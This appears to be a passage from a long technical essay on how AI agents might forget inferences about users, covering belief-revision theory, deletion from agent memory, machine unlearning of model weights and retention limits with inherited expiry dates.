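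Deletion makes the most difference when someone wants inferences about many users at once. If the inferences are stored, one text search across a million accounts lists every user marked as pregnant. If they have been deleted, someone has to run a model over a million chat histories, which costs money and is hard to do unnoticed on the operator's own machines.

This reply doesn't cover every case. A thief who copies the chat histories can run any model on them without the operator seeing a query. Some agents, such as ChatGPT, also reread old chats in the background, so the prompt comes from the software itself. And a harmless-looking request such as "What should I buy her for October?" can depend on a pregnancy without mentioning it. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule meant to stop a determined reader of the records, but it is much weaker against a rule meant to change the agent's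 everyday behavior.

### Breaking every argument for a belief

Logicians worked on a cleaner version of this problem decades before agents had memories. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied *contraction*, the removal of a belief from a set of beliefs. In their model, a person's belief set $K$ already contains everything that follows from it. If $\mathrm{Cn}$ stands for "all the logical consequences of", and $K \div p$ is what remains after giving up the belief $p$, then a successful contraction requires

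$$p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p),$$

except where $p$ is a truth of logic, which nobody can give up. In words, $p$ must not follow from what is left. If the three questions really did imply the pregnancy, deleting only the agent's line would not count as contraction at all.

Another of their conditions, called *recovery*, would make a bad privacy rule. It requires that adding $p$ back restores every belief that was removed along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had children. If a reliable source then tells him that she did have a child, he still has no reason to believe that she had a son and a daughter. An agent that has dropped both "probably pregnant" and "due around October" should not regain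 the due date because the woman later mentions that she is pregnant.

Theories built on a *belief base* avoid this result. The base lists only what a person believes independently. Any other belief is "merely derived" and disappears automatically once its support is gone. An agent's raw records are rather like a belief base, and its inferences are like derived beliefs, except that the agent's software stores the inferences beside the records, where they can outlast their support. The forgetting rule deletes the stored copy, but in the theory a person can lose a derived belief only by removing something from the base.

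Sven Ove Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) gives a general way to choose which beliefs to remove in order to give up a belief $p$. A *kernel* for $p$ is a set of beliefs that implies $p$ but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. To give up $p$, one must remove at least one belief from every kernel, because any kernel left intact still implies $p$.

### A weaker standard from databases

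Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, propose a weaker requirement than contraction. After a deletion, the remaining data must allow no inference about the deleted value that was not already possible when that value was first entered. In their example table, anyone living in Irvine, California, must have the area code 714 or 949. If Alice's area code was entered before her city, deleting the code means deleting the city too, because the city narrows the code to two possibilities. If her city was entered first, it can stay.

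Taking the order of entry into account greatly reduces the number of further deletions. In a Twitter dataset, erasing one value required 0.29 further deletions on average, compared with 321 for the best method that ignored the order. In sensor data from a university campus, the figures were 5.4 and 1,022.

For an agent's inferences, however, this standard would require almost nothing. The paper does not use it that way, since it has the database recompute derived data after deleting the underlying values. The woman's three questions were all in the store before the agent wrote "probably pregnant", so the conclusion was already possible and all three could stay. The operator would have to delete only evidence that arrived afterwards. That would undo whatever the operator added by recording the inference, which is a reasonable aim, but the conclusion would be as easy to reach as it was on 27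 March.

The guarantee also relies on a list of known dependencies. For the Twitter test, the researchers wrote 11 rules by hand. Nobody could write down all the ways a language model might infer that someone is pregnant. The 2026 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues calls what such a list misses "slack", and proposes that a system either bound it or report it as remaining risk. The paper also warns that extra deletions can give a secret away. If an operator deletes a woman's questions about folic acid and maternity leave but keeps the rest of her March chats, anyone who can see which entries were deleted can guess why.

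### Testing deletion on scattered evidence

*MemCut* measures how well deletion works when the evidence is spread over months of conversation. The researchers designed 456 secrets and placed them in 15 long fictional conversations averaging 2,893 turns each. GPT-6 wrote the dialogue from their plans, and the researchers checked every turn. For each secret, they marked the turns that state it (the *disclosure*), about eight turns that support it without stating it, and about 27 that resemble evidence but prove nothing.

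They also marked each secret's *sufficient sets*, the smallest combinations of evidence from which it follows. These are Hansson's kernels under another name, and a typical secret has about 16 of them. If $D$ is the disclosure and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of sufficient sets, a set of deletions $X$ makes the system forget the secret when

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

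The evidence turns in such an $X$ form a *cut*. The smallest cut averages three turns and never exceeds five, so in principle forgetting an inference requires removing only a few turns.

The tests covered five memory designs, each with four recent models. Two store the conversation word for word and search it by single turn or by whole session. MemoryBank adds daily summaries to the raw text, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as short narratives, and LightMem keeps only consolidated notes. After each deletion, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret. *Native recovery* is the share of secrets for which the model answered correctly using the agent's own search. *Residual recovery* is the share for which it answered correctly when the researchers gave it every surviving item that came from the disclosure or the evidence.

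The first deletion removed the disclosure and everything derived from it. In a second cleanup, the software used the user's deletion request to search memory and had the model choose 10 of the 20 closest turns to delete. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Memory design | Disclosure deleted: native | Disclosure deleted: residual | Ten more deleted: native | Ten more deleted: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
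| Raw text, searched by turn | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Raw text, searched by session | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Deleting the disclosure left residual recovery at 85 to 99 per cent. Ten more deletions, twice as many as any secret needed, still left it at 39 to 76 per cent. An inference that the user never stated starts out roughly like the cases in the first two columns, with no disclosure to delete and all the evidence still available.

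The native figures give some support to the reply to the emptiness objection. Once the explicit statement was gone, the agent mentioned the secret much less often, even when asked about it directly. *MemCut* did not test unrelated requests, such as holiday planning, where the secret would probably come up even less often.

### Why the assistant's silence misleads

A user who wants to check a deletion will naturally ask the agent about the secret and feel reassured if it doesn't know. *MemCut* measures how far that reassurance is wrong with the *hidden-risk share*, the portion of residual recovery that the agent's own search misses:

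$$\frac{\text{residual} - \text{native}}{\text{residual}}.$$

With DeepSeek's model and a memory of raw text searched by turn, this share rose from 5 per cent before any deletion to $(44.3 - 10.3)/44.3$, or about 77 per cent, after the cleanup. The share rose in all 20 combinations of memory design and model, so the agent's silence became less informative as the operator deleted more.

The same search tool finds the records to delete and, later, the records used to answer questions. So evidence that it ranks low is likely to survive the cleanup and then be missing from the results when the user checks. That evidence could still turn up after a differently worded question or an upgrade to the search software.

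Search was also the main reason why cleanup failed. The 20 candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence, so deleting all 20 lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 points more than deleting the ten that the model chose. Searching more widely helped far more. When the model picked its ten from 60 candidates, residual recovery fell by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Across all these variations, if $k$ is the average number of evidence turns deleted per secret, residual recovery in per cent was close to

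$$13\,(8.2 - k).$$

A deleter that chooses turns by similarity brings the line to zero only after removing nearly all of the eight or so evidence turns. A deleter that knew which sets of turns were enough to work out the inference could stop after removing three.

*Relation chains* were the hardest secrets to remove, although they had the smallest cuts (2.7 turns on average). In a relation chain, the secret follows from links between different people or organisations. In one case, the user wants the agent to forget that a firm their company hired, Arden Advisory, belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer. This rests on four links:

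- the company hired Arden;
- Nina Shah owns Arden;
- Nina is married to Ravi Shah;
- Ravi is the chief financial officer.

Two turns support each link, and deleting both turns for any one link breaks the chain. A turn about a table booked for the Shahs' wedding anniversary, however, shares hardly any words with the deletion request. The evidence ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity, among distractions such as a booking at the Arden Hotel. From 20 candidates, the model deleted one turn about the hiring and one about the ownership, which broke neither link. It deleted both turns about the marriage only when it had 50 candidates. Excluding the design that searches by session, 72 per cent of relation chains remained recoverable after the standard cleanup, compared with 24 per cent of secrets that depend on adding up several values.

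The researchers assembled these deletion methods from existing search tools as baselines, and a purpose-built eraser might do much better. In the Arden case, it could follow the names from one record to the next, though nobody has tested this. For an inference, the operator may also have a record of what it was derived from, which gives the eraser a better starting point than a similarity search. The eraser may still miss other sets of records that are sufficient to reach the same conclusion, because the agent needed only one set.

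### A cut for the pregnancy example

The woman's questions don't strictly imply that she is pregnant, so a cut in her case depends on how much suspicion the operator will tolerate. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 4 per cent of women of her age are pregnant, which is odds of 1 to 24. Suppose also that pregnant women are 4 times as likely as others to ask about morning nausea, 10 times as likely to ask about folic acid, and 8 times as likely to look up maternity leave. If the three clues are otherwise independent, the odds multiply:

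$$\frac{1}{24} \times 4 \times 10 \times 8 \approx 13.3,$$

which is a probability of about 93 per cent.

| Questions left in the history | Chance that she is pregnant |
|---|---|
| All three | 93% |
| Folic acid and leave | 77% |
| Nausea and folic acid | 63% |
| Nausea and leave | 57% |
| Folic acid only | 29% |
| Leave only | 25% |
| Nausea only | 14% |
| None | 4% |

If "probably" means more than 50 per cent, any two of the three questions are enough to support the inference, so two must be deleted, and it doesn't matter which. With a threshold of 60 per cent, deleting the folic acid question alone is enough. At 20 per cent, the questions about folic acid and leave are each enough on their own, so both must be deleted. Chakraborty and colleagues criticise existing methods of this kind for treating each dependency as either certain or absent. Ignoring weak clues can leave behind several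 that together support the inference, while treating them all as certain deletes far too much.

Deleting raw records also removes things she may want, such as the answer about her employer's leave policy, which she might well need again and never asked the operator to delete. The loss grows with the number of clues. If any two of ten such questions were enough to support the inference, the operator would have to delete nine. The forgetting rule avoids this loss by leaving raw records alone, but those records may still allow the agent to work out the conclusion again.

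### What no deletion reaches

If all three questions were deleted, an observer would still put the chance at 4 per cent, as for any woman of her age. That figure and the multipliers for nausea and folic acid come from general knowledge about people. Models learn such patterns in training, and doctors and shopkeepers know them too, so changing one user's records cannot remove them. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest judging a deletion by how far the remaining data moves an observer's estimate from what it would have been without that data. Leaving only the nausea question, for example, would raise the estimate from 4 to 14 per cent.

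An agent can infer more from general knowledge when it combines it with ordinary facts about the user. If the profile also records that she is 31 and recently married, the estimated chance that she is pregnant is higher than 4 per cent before she asks anything. Neither fact is an inference about pregnancy, and the agent may need both for other tasks.

Other people hold evidence as well. Her partner may ask his own agent about paternity leave, and her sister may email a friend about becoming an aunt. The operator can't find these records by following lineage from her account, and deleting them would mean interfering with someone else's memory. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) notes more generally that users' own behaviour can create connections between data that a company cannot track and therefore cannot properly delete. An agent with a search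 tool might also find the fact outside its memory, for example on a public gift list.

Finally, a deletion that works at first can fail later, when the user supplies more data or the operator switches to a better model, so Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a system has to keep checking its deletions. Suppose that on 27 April the operator goes beyond the forgetting rule and deletes two of the woman's questions, leaving only the one about nausea. On 5 May she asks which prams fit in a small car. If pregnant women are 12 times as likely as others to ask that, the estimated chance that she is pregnant rises from 14 to 67 per cent, and the agent can write "probably pregnant" again.

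## Removing inferences from model weights

The last sense of forgetting concerns the model's weights and matters only if someone has trained the model on the user's data. Most agents work without such training. The agent in the pregnancy example could use "probably pregnant" every day for a month without changing any weights. Once the operator had deleted the stored records, there would be nothing to remove from the model. Many operators also can't alter the model their agent runs on, and as Xie and colleagues point out, methods that change the weights do not apply to a frozen model.

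### How facts about a user reach the weights

Inferences most commonly enter a model's weights through training on chats. Several AI companies train later models on consumers' conversations, usually unless the user opts out. If the woman's chats are in the training set, so is any reply in which the agent told her to avoid brie because she was pregnant. One remark among millions of conversations will often have little effect on the model, but models do memorise some personal details. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives emails and phone numbers as examples.

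An operator can also fine-tune a model for one user by training it further on her data. This often produces an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that the software adds to a shared model. Some research agents use such weights as their memory instead of written notes. Traces of the user are probably much stronger in these weights, because the training data concerns nobody else.

Storing what a model learns about a user in a separate adapter makes deletion easier. If the adapter is its own file, trained only on her data, the operator can delete it and leave the shared model unchanged. To remove one inference and keep the rest, the operator can train a new adapter on the remaining records, which takes far less computation than retraining a whole model.

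### Exact and approximate unlearning

When her data has gone into a shared model, the operator needs *machine unlearning*, a way of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define the strict version. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $A$ the training procedure. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so $A(D)$ can come out differently each time. An unlearning procedure $U$ is *exact* if

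$$U(A(D), D_f) \quad\text{and}\quad A(D \setminus D_f)$$

have the same distribution. If someone ran both many times, the unlearned models would be statistically indistinguishable from models retrained without the data. Giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough. *Approximate* unlearning allows some difference between the two. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how large the difference can be, but those for large language models mostly rely on tests.

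A model that has unlearned a fact should be ignorant of it, not deny it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes that the model should be as uncertain about the fact as one that never saw it. Without the woman's chats, a model might estimate a 4 per cent chance that she is pregnant, as for any woman of her age. A model that always answered that she was not pregnant would fail this standard, and its certainty would hint at the fact it was supposed to forget.

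### Retraining in pieces

Retraining from scratch without the data is exact by definition, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper scheme in *Machine Unlearning* (2021):

1. Split the training data into *shards*, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by a vote.
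4. To remove a record, delete it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

If training on all the data costs $10 million and the operator uses 20 equal shards, removing one record costs $500,000. If $k$ records lie in random shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is $20(1 - 0.95^k)$.

| Records to remove at once | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.5 million |
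| 5 | 4.5 | $2.3 million |
| 20 | 12.8 | $6.4 million |
| 100 | 19.9 | $9.9 million |

The saving almost vanishes at 100 records, and a retention limit would make far more inferences than that expire every day. An operator could instead sort the training data into shards by expiry date and drop each shard's model when its data expires, without retraining anything. But this would be a poor way to build a large language model, because the operator would have to run 20 models for every answer, each trained on only a twentieth of the data.

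An operator might also hope to calculate the change using only the trained model and the deleted records. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) argues that this works only if the model stores enough about its training data. For example, suppose a model stores only the most common hobby in its data. If the data covers three cyclists and one swimmer, it stores "cycling", and it would store the same word for three cyclists and one rower. After the cyclists ask for deletion, the model should store "swimming" in the first case and "rowing" in the second, but the operator cannot tell which is right from the stored word and the cyclists' records. The model would have to retain more about the people in its data to make this kind of forgetting possible.

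### Adjusting the weights directly

Most methods for language models adjust the existing weights instead of retraining the model. The older ones build on *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training measures the model's *loss* on a text, which is high when the model gives the actual next words a low probability. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent does the same calculation on the text to be forgotten but moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the loss.

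The loss has no upper limit, so if the steps continue for long enough they ruin the model's writing on every subject. The usual remedy is to train on data worth keeping at the same time, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Negative preference optimisation, a method from 2024, also reduces the pressure on each forget example as the model becomes less likely to reproduce it.

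Representation-based methods change the model's internal activations. The best-known one, RMU, also from 2024, adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted topic produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations for other text stay close to their original values. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever the topic comes up.

The ranking of methods depends heavily on how they are scored. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison under matched conditions in which leaving privacy out of the total score reversed a ranking. In the selected studies whose tests they compared, they found plenty of evidence on whether models stop giving the answer, but much less on whether the effect persists after later changes.

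### An inference has no document to forget

All of these methods need a *forget set*, the examples that the model is trained away from. For a document, the set contains the document and its copies. The inference "probably pregnant" may never have appeared in the training data, but a model trained on the woman's three questions could still associate her with pregnancy, so the operator has to guess which examples to include.

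Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, define the set one would ideally use. Let $\mathcal{M}$ measure how easily someone can recover the fact from a model. An example $j$ belongs in the set if retraining without it would make recovery noticeably harder:

$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) - \mathcal{M}(\theta^{(-j)}) \ge \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta^{(-j)}$ are the weights after retraining without example $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. Nobody can calculate this for a large dataset, because it takes one retraining per example. Even if it could be calculated, the test can miss examples whose evidence overlaps. In the pregnancy example, any two of the three questions are enough for "probably". If $\mathcal{M}$ records only whether the model still reaches that conclusion, removing one question at a time changes nothing, and the test would leave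 out all three.

Khan and colleagues approximate the set by linking training examples that share names, relationships, values or meaning. Their software starts from the known examples, spreads a score along the links and trains the model to forget high-scoring neighbours too, though less strongly. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, using the small model GPT-2 Medium. They then tried to recover the facts through paraphrases, related questions and other indirect prompts. About 93 per cent of these attempts succeeded when the forget set contained only the known examples. Adding the neighbours reduced this to 47 per cent. A rival method reduced it to 38 per cent but seriously damaged the model's other knowledge.

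A single unlearned fact can also be inferred from others that the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned that Bridgewater Township, New Jersey, is in Somerset County. It retained the facts that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which make the unlearned fact a good guess.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes putting everything that leads to the target into the forget set, including paraphrases, building blocks and chains of reasoning. For an inference about a person, this can remove too much. The inference that someone is probably pregnant may rely on the knowledge that pregnant women often take folic acid, and a model that had unlearned that fact would give worse advice to everyone.

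### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Even if a model stops giving the answer, light retraining may be enough to restore it. McKinney and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology with three methods, two older ones and their own, then trained the results for only another 200 steps. Nearly all of the lost performance returned. When the new training text contains the forgotten material, the model may simply have learned it again. But for the two older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also restored the original scores. Those articles can hardly have taught the model so much specialised biology in 200 steps, so the knowledge must have survived in some form. The researchers' own method held up better against the Wikipedia text, but not against harmless papers on related biology.

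*BLUR* (2025) likewise found that training on harmless text could partly undo unlearning, and that the effect was stronger the more the text overlapped with the forgotten material. Because further training is routine, an agent's model could recover a deleted fact during its next update without anyone attacking it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains why further training can undo unlearning. Existing methods mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which such training easily restores, and leave the weaker patterns largely alone. Changes to the weaker patterns are much harder to reverse.

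*SoK* (2025), a review, concludes from such results that current methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. It cites an attack that recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge just by adding specially chosen strings to the prompt. The review also warns that an attacker who can freely optimise the model's numerical inputs can make it produce facts it never learned, so a fair test must compare the model with one that never had the information.

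Compression can bring knowledge back as well. Operators often *quantize* a model, which means rounding its weights so that it runs faster and needs less memory. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the problem. With $N$ bits per weight, the rounding step is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

Unlearning methods try to change a model as little as possible to protect its other abilities, which makes their changes easy to lose when the weights are rounded. For example, if weights range from −1 to 1, unlearning might move one of them from 0.30 to 0.28. With 4 bits, the possible values are 0.125 apart, so both numbers round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the possible values are about 0.008 apart, so the two numbers stay different after rounding.

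Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten facts | The same after 4-bit rounding | Accuracy on other facts, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB (ascent, held close to the original model) | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| GradDiff (ascent plus training on other facts) | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
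| SalUn (changes only the most relevant weights) | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| Khan and Sohel's method | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Khan and Sohel's own method resists rounding, but it also destroys nearly everything else the model had learned about the authors. The experiment simulated rounding adapter weights that stay separate from the main model. When they merged the adapter into the model before 4-bit rounding, the forgotten facts did not return. Earlier work that they cite did find the problem in merged models, but under a different rounding scheme. The risk that rounding restores forgotten facts therefore depends on how the operator deploys the model.

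### The best results so far

Methods for removing facts from model weights have improved. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts it should forget. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance from that answer. This divergence has an upper limit, so the training loss can't grow without end as it can in gradient ascent. The paper counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every rewording of the question, including versions that follow unrelated questions and answers.

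By that test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered none of the questions about a set of obscure facts. Further training on unrelated topics, or on the data used to protect the model's other knowledge, brought back little of what it had forgotten. After retraining on part of the forgotten material, the model revealed little or none of the rest. This is far better than the near-complete return in McKinney and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment targeted broad competence in biology, which may be harder to remove than an obscure fact. If so, a rule about personal conclusions would be easier to carry out.

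Compression is also less likely to undo the forgetting produced by some newer methods. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting lasted when the model was compressed to 8 bits and to 4 bits, though the 4-bit model lost some general ability.

McKinney and colleagues' method comes closest to imitating retraining. With TOFU, researchers can compare the model after removal with a second model trained without the chosen authors. The "forget quality" score is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models' answers, so a value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference. Their method scored 0.87 after removing 5 per cent of the authors and 0.85 after removing 10 per cent, while a strong earlier method scored 0.63 and 0.02. A high p-value does not prove that the models are the same, and the paper offers no formal guarantee.

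To counter relearning, they save the change in the weights and apply it again after each round of training. This restored much of the forgetting, even in models retrained on the forgotten text. Under a retention limit, an operator would accumulate these saved changes, which could leak information. Xu and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after unlearning can expose the removed information, and a saved change records the difference between those two versions.

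### Weights, memory and tools together

An agent may have the same fact in its weights and its memory, and be able to look it up with a tool. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, built a benchmark called AUBench to test all three together. They made two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, then gave them a mem0 memory, a search tool with a fixed set of local pages, or both. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other authors:

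| Condition | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, weights alone | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| After unlearning, weights alone | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| With memory | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| With search | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| With both | 36.9 | 63.0 |

Of the three methods tested on this model, this one appeared to produce the most forgetting when the researchers tested the weights alone, and the least when they tested the complete agent. Testing the weights is therefore a poor way to predict what the agent will say.

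Lin and colleagues also conclude that memory restored access to the deleted facts, but their evidence is weak. They report that neither the memory nor the search pages contained any record of the forgotten authors, in which case memory can't have supplied the missing answers. It may have led the model to phrase its answers more like the correct ones, which would raise a score based on shared words. Search can't explain the last row either, because the agent used it for only 0.5 per cent of the questions about forgotten authors. They also give no score for the original model with memory, so the effect of unlearning on the complete agent is unknown.

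*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *backflow* for the movement of facts between the two stores. Suppose the operator deletes "probably pregnant" and every memory written from it, but has already trained the woman's adapter on her April chats. The adapter could lead the agent to mention the baby while planning a holiday, and the software would save that as a new memory. Conversely, if the operator cleans the adapter but overlooks that memory, the next round of training can put the inference back into the weights.

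The system cleans the memory before it changes the weights. It adds the deleted items to a blocklist that every search checks, then finds the summaries and other entries derived from them. It removes entries that depend only on deleted items and keeps those that other records still support, which preserves useful memories but may leave an inference inside them. Finally, it trains the model to answer the forgotten questions as uncertainly as a model with random weights would, while training it normally on the rest.

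Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model that had to forget 100 exam questions. They measured privacy by how well an attacker could tell from the model's loss whether a question had been in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

| What the system cleaned | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on unseen questions | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
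| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both stores worked best, though most of the improvement came from cleaning the weights. The model also did much worse on the forgotten questions than on comparable ones it had never seen. A model that had never seen either set would presumably do about equally well on both, so the gap reveals which questions someone removed. The main experiments compare the two kinds of cleaning but do not track whether facts move from one store to the other (backflow). The paper's evidence for backflow is a single case study.

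The blocklist would also give limited protection against an inference returning, because it holds the identifiers of deleted memories. If the woman's three questions remain in her history and the agent again infers from them that she is pregnant, the new memory will have a new identifier and the blocklist won't exclude it. The model could then learn about the pregnancy in the next training run, either from that memory or from the questions themselves.

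## What a time limit on inferences can bound

If an operator keeps its users' data out of training, a retention limit has to deal only with the agent's memory. What the limit achieves there depends on which records it covers and when the time for each one starts to run. Suppose the woman in the pregnancy example asked her three questions on 3, 10 and 27 March, and the agent wrote "probably pregnant" on 28 March. An operator could apply a 30-day limit in four ways:

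- *Inferences only.* The agent's conclusions expire 30 days after it writes them, and raw records stay. This is the forgetting rule as worded.
- *Raw records only.* Messages, files and logs expire 30 days after they arrive, and derived memory stays.
- *Separate dates.* Both expire, and each item gets 30 days from the day the software stores it.
- *Inherited dates.* Both expire, but a derived memory takes the expiry date of its oldest source.

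| Rule | "Probably pregnant" | What memory may still hold in June |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences only | Goes on 27 April | The three questions, which support the same conclusion |
| Raw records only | Stays | The conclusion, without the evidence |
| Separate dates | Goes on 27 April | A newer copy of the conclusion |
| Inherited dates | Goes on 2 April | Nothing, unless she supplies new evidence |

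If only inferences expire, the agent can work out the pregnancy again from the questions. If only raw records expire, the agent keeps its conclusion without the evidence, so by June nobody can check it. An operator that automatically deletes old chats but keeps the memories written from them is in effect applying the second policy, perhaps unintentionally.

Giving each item its own expiry date seems like a remedy, because no item in memory is ever more than 30 days old. An operator is also likely to get this arrangement by default. *AMV-L* (2026), which proposes a way to manage agent memory, reports that most agent frameworks set a separate expiry time for each item, which is simple to implement.

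### How an inference renews itself

When each record has its own expiry date, rewriting a conclusion gives it a new deadline. The holiday line of 15 April, which ends "expecting a baby", expires on 15 May. If a summary on 10 May repeats that conclusion, the new copy lasts until 9 June. Every record is deleted on time, but the conclusion stays in memory as long as the agent rewrites it at least once every 30 days.

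The same thing can happen within a single chat when the limit is a number of messages instead of days. In one version of Ohrimenko's Paris example, the model sees only the five most recent messages, so it writes message 8 from messages 3 to 7. It can no longer see the user's statement in message 1, but it can still see message 4, which draws on that statement, and it reveals the location again in message 8.

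Some software renews its conclusions by design. In *streaming* user profiling, a model writes each profile $P_n$ from the previous profile and the latest batch of the user's posts, $B_n$:

$$P_n = f(B_n, P_{n-1}).$$

With separate dates, each new profile would get a fresh 30 days, so the limit would never remove anything the model kept copying. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on posts from more than 7,000 users of five Chinese platforms. The models kept old interests too long and were slow to detect new ones. Even so, passing on the old profile gave better predictions than starting afresh or giving the model many posts at once, so operators have a commercial reason to let old profiles carry over into new ones.

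An operator also can't count on the model to drop a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a pilot with 12 models but only two invented users. GPT-5.5 started with three facts about a user and had an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. No model retracted an inference in response to a contradiction from the user. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time.

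Rewriting can also make a guess sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents sometimes stated a claim more confidently in their notes than the user had, much as the holiday line drops the word "probably".

A time limit that restarts at each retrieval, like the decay function in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), is weaker still, because the agent can renew a memory by retrieving it, without rewriting it.

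### The bound under inherited dates

Inherited dates prevent renewal because a copy can't outlive its source. "Probably pregnant" draws on all three questions, the oldest from 3 March, so it expires on 2 April, five days after the agent wrote it. The agent might draw the conclusion again the next day from the two remaining questions, but that line would expire on 9 April with the question about folic acid. Using the invented odds from the discussion of cuts, an observer who read everything in memory would estimate:

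| Period | Questions left | Chance that she is pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 2 April | All three | 93% |
| 2 to 9 April | Folic acid and leave | 77% |
| 9 to 26 April | Leave only | 25% |
| After 26 April | None | 4% |

The example suggests that, in general, the agent's memory at any moment reveals no more about the user than her last 30 days of input do. Nobody appears to have published this limit as a theorem about agent memory, but it follows in a few steps from known results.

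Let $T$ be the retention period. A raw record $r$ that arrives at time $a(r)$ expires at $e(r) = a(r) + T$. A derived memory $d$ with parents $P(d)$ expires at

$$e(d) = \min_{p \in P(d)} e(p).$$

1. Each parent is either a raw record or another derived memory, which took its own date from its parents. Following the lineage back, $d$ expires exactly $T$ days after the arrival of its oldest raw ancestor.
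2. If $d$ is still in memory at time $t$, then all of its raw ancestors arrived within the last $T$ days.
3. When the model wrote $d$, the text depended only on the model's context, its weights and chance. The context consisted of $d$'s parents, and the same reasoning applies to them. The content of $d$ therefore depends only on recent raw records, the weights and chance.
4. The same is true of every surviving item. Let $M_t$ be the whole memory, $D_t$ the raw records of the last $T$ days and $R$ the model's random choices. Then $M_t = f(D_t, R)$.

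Now let $S$ be any fact about the user. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, says that processing data cannot add information about $S$. If $R$ gives no further information about $S$ to someone who already knows $D_t$, then

$$I(S; M_t) \le I(S; D_t).$$

Here $I(S; X)$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. The intuition is simple. Anyone who had the last $T$ days of input could run the same software on it and produce a memory of the same kind, so having the memory can't help them guess better than having the input. (In a conversation, $D_t$ must also include any surviving messages from the agent that the user was answering, because "yes" means little without the question.)

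The closest published result is the proof by Ameur and colleagues that a memory outside the closure of a deleted record can't depend on that record. The steps above apply their reasoning to all expired records at once. Their proof assumes that raw records are independent of one another, which would be unrealistic here because the woman's March and May messages may concern the same pregnancy. The bound doesn't need that assumption because it is a weaker claim. Under the bound, new messages can still reveal an old fact, but the expired ones add nothing to what the new ones reveal.

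The inequality holds for every method of inference, including models that don't exist yet. A better model may extract more information from the last 30 days of data, but only up to the amount the data contains.

Inherited expiry dates are simple to enforce once the lineage exists. *Efficient Management of Short-Lived Data* describes databases that store an expiry time with each record and answer queries only from records that are still valid. If the software fails and the model reads an expired record, whatever it writes inherits a date that has already passed.

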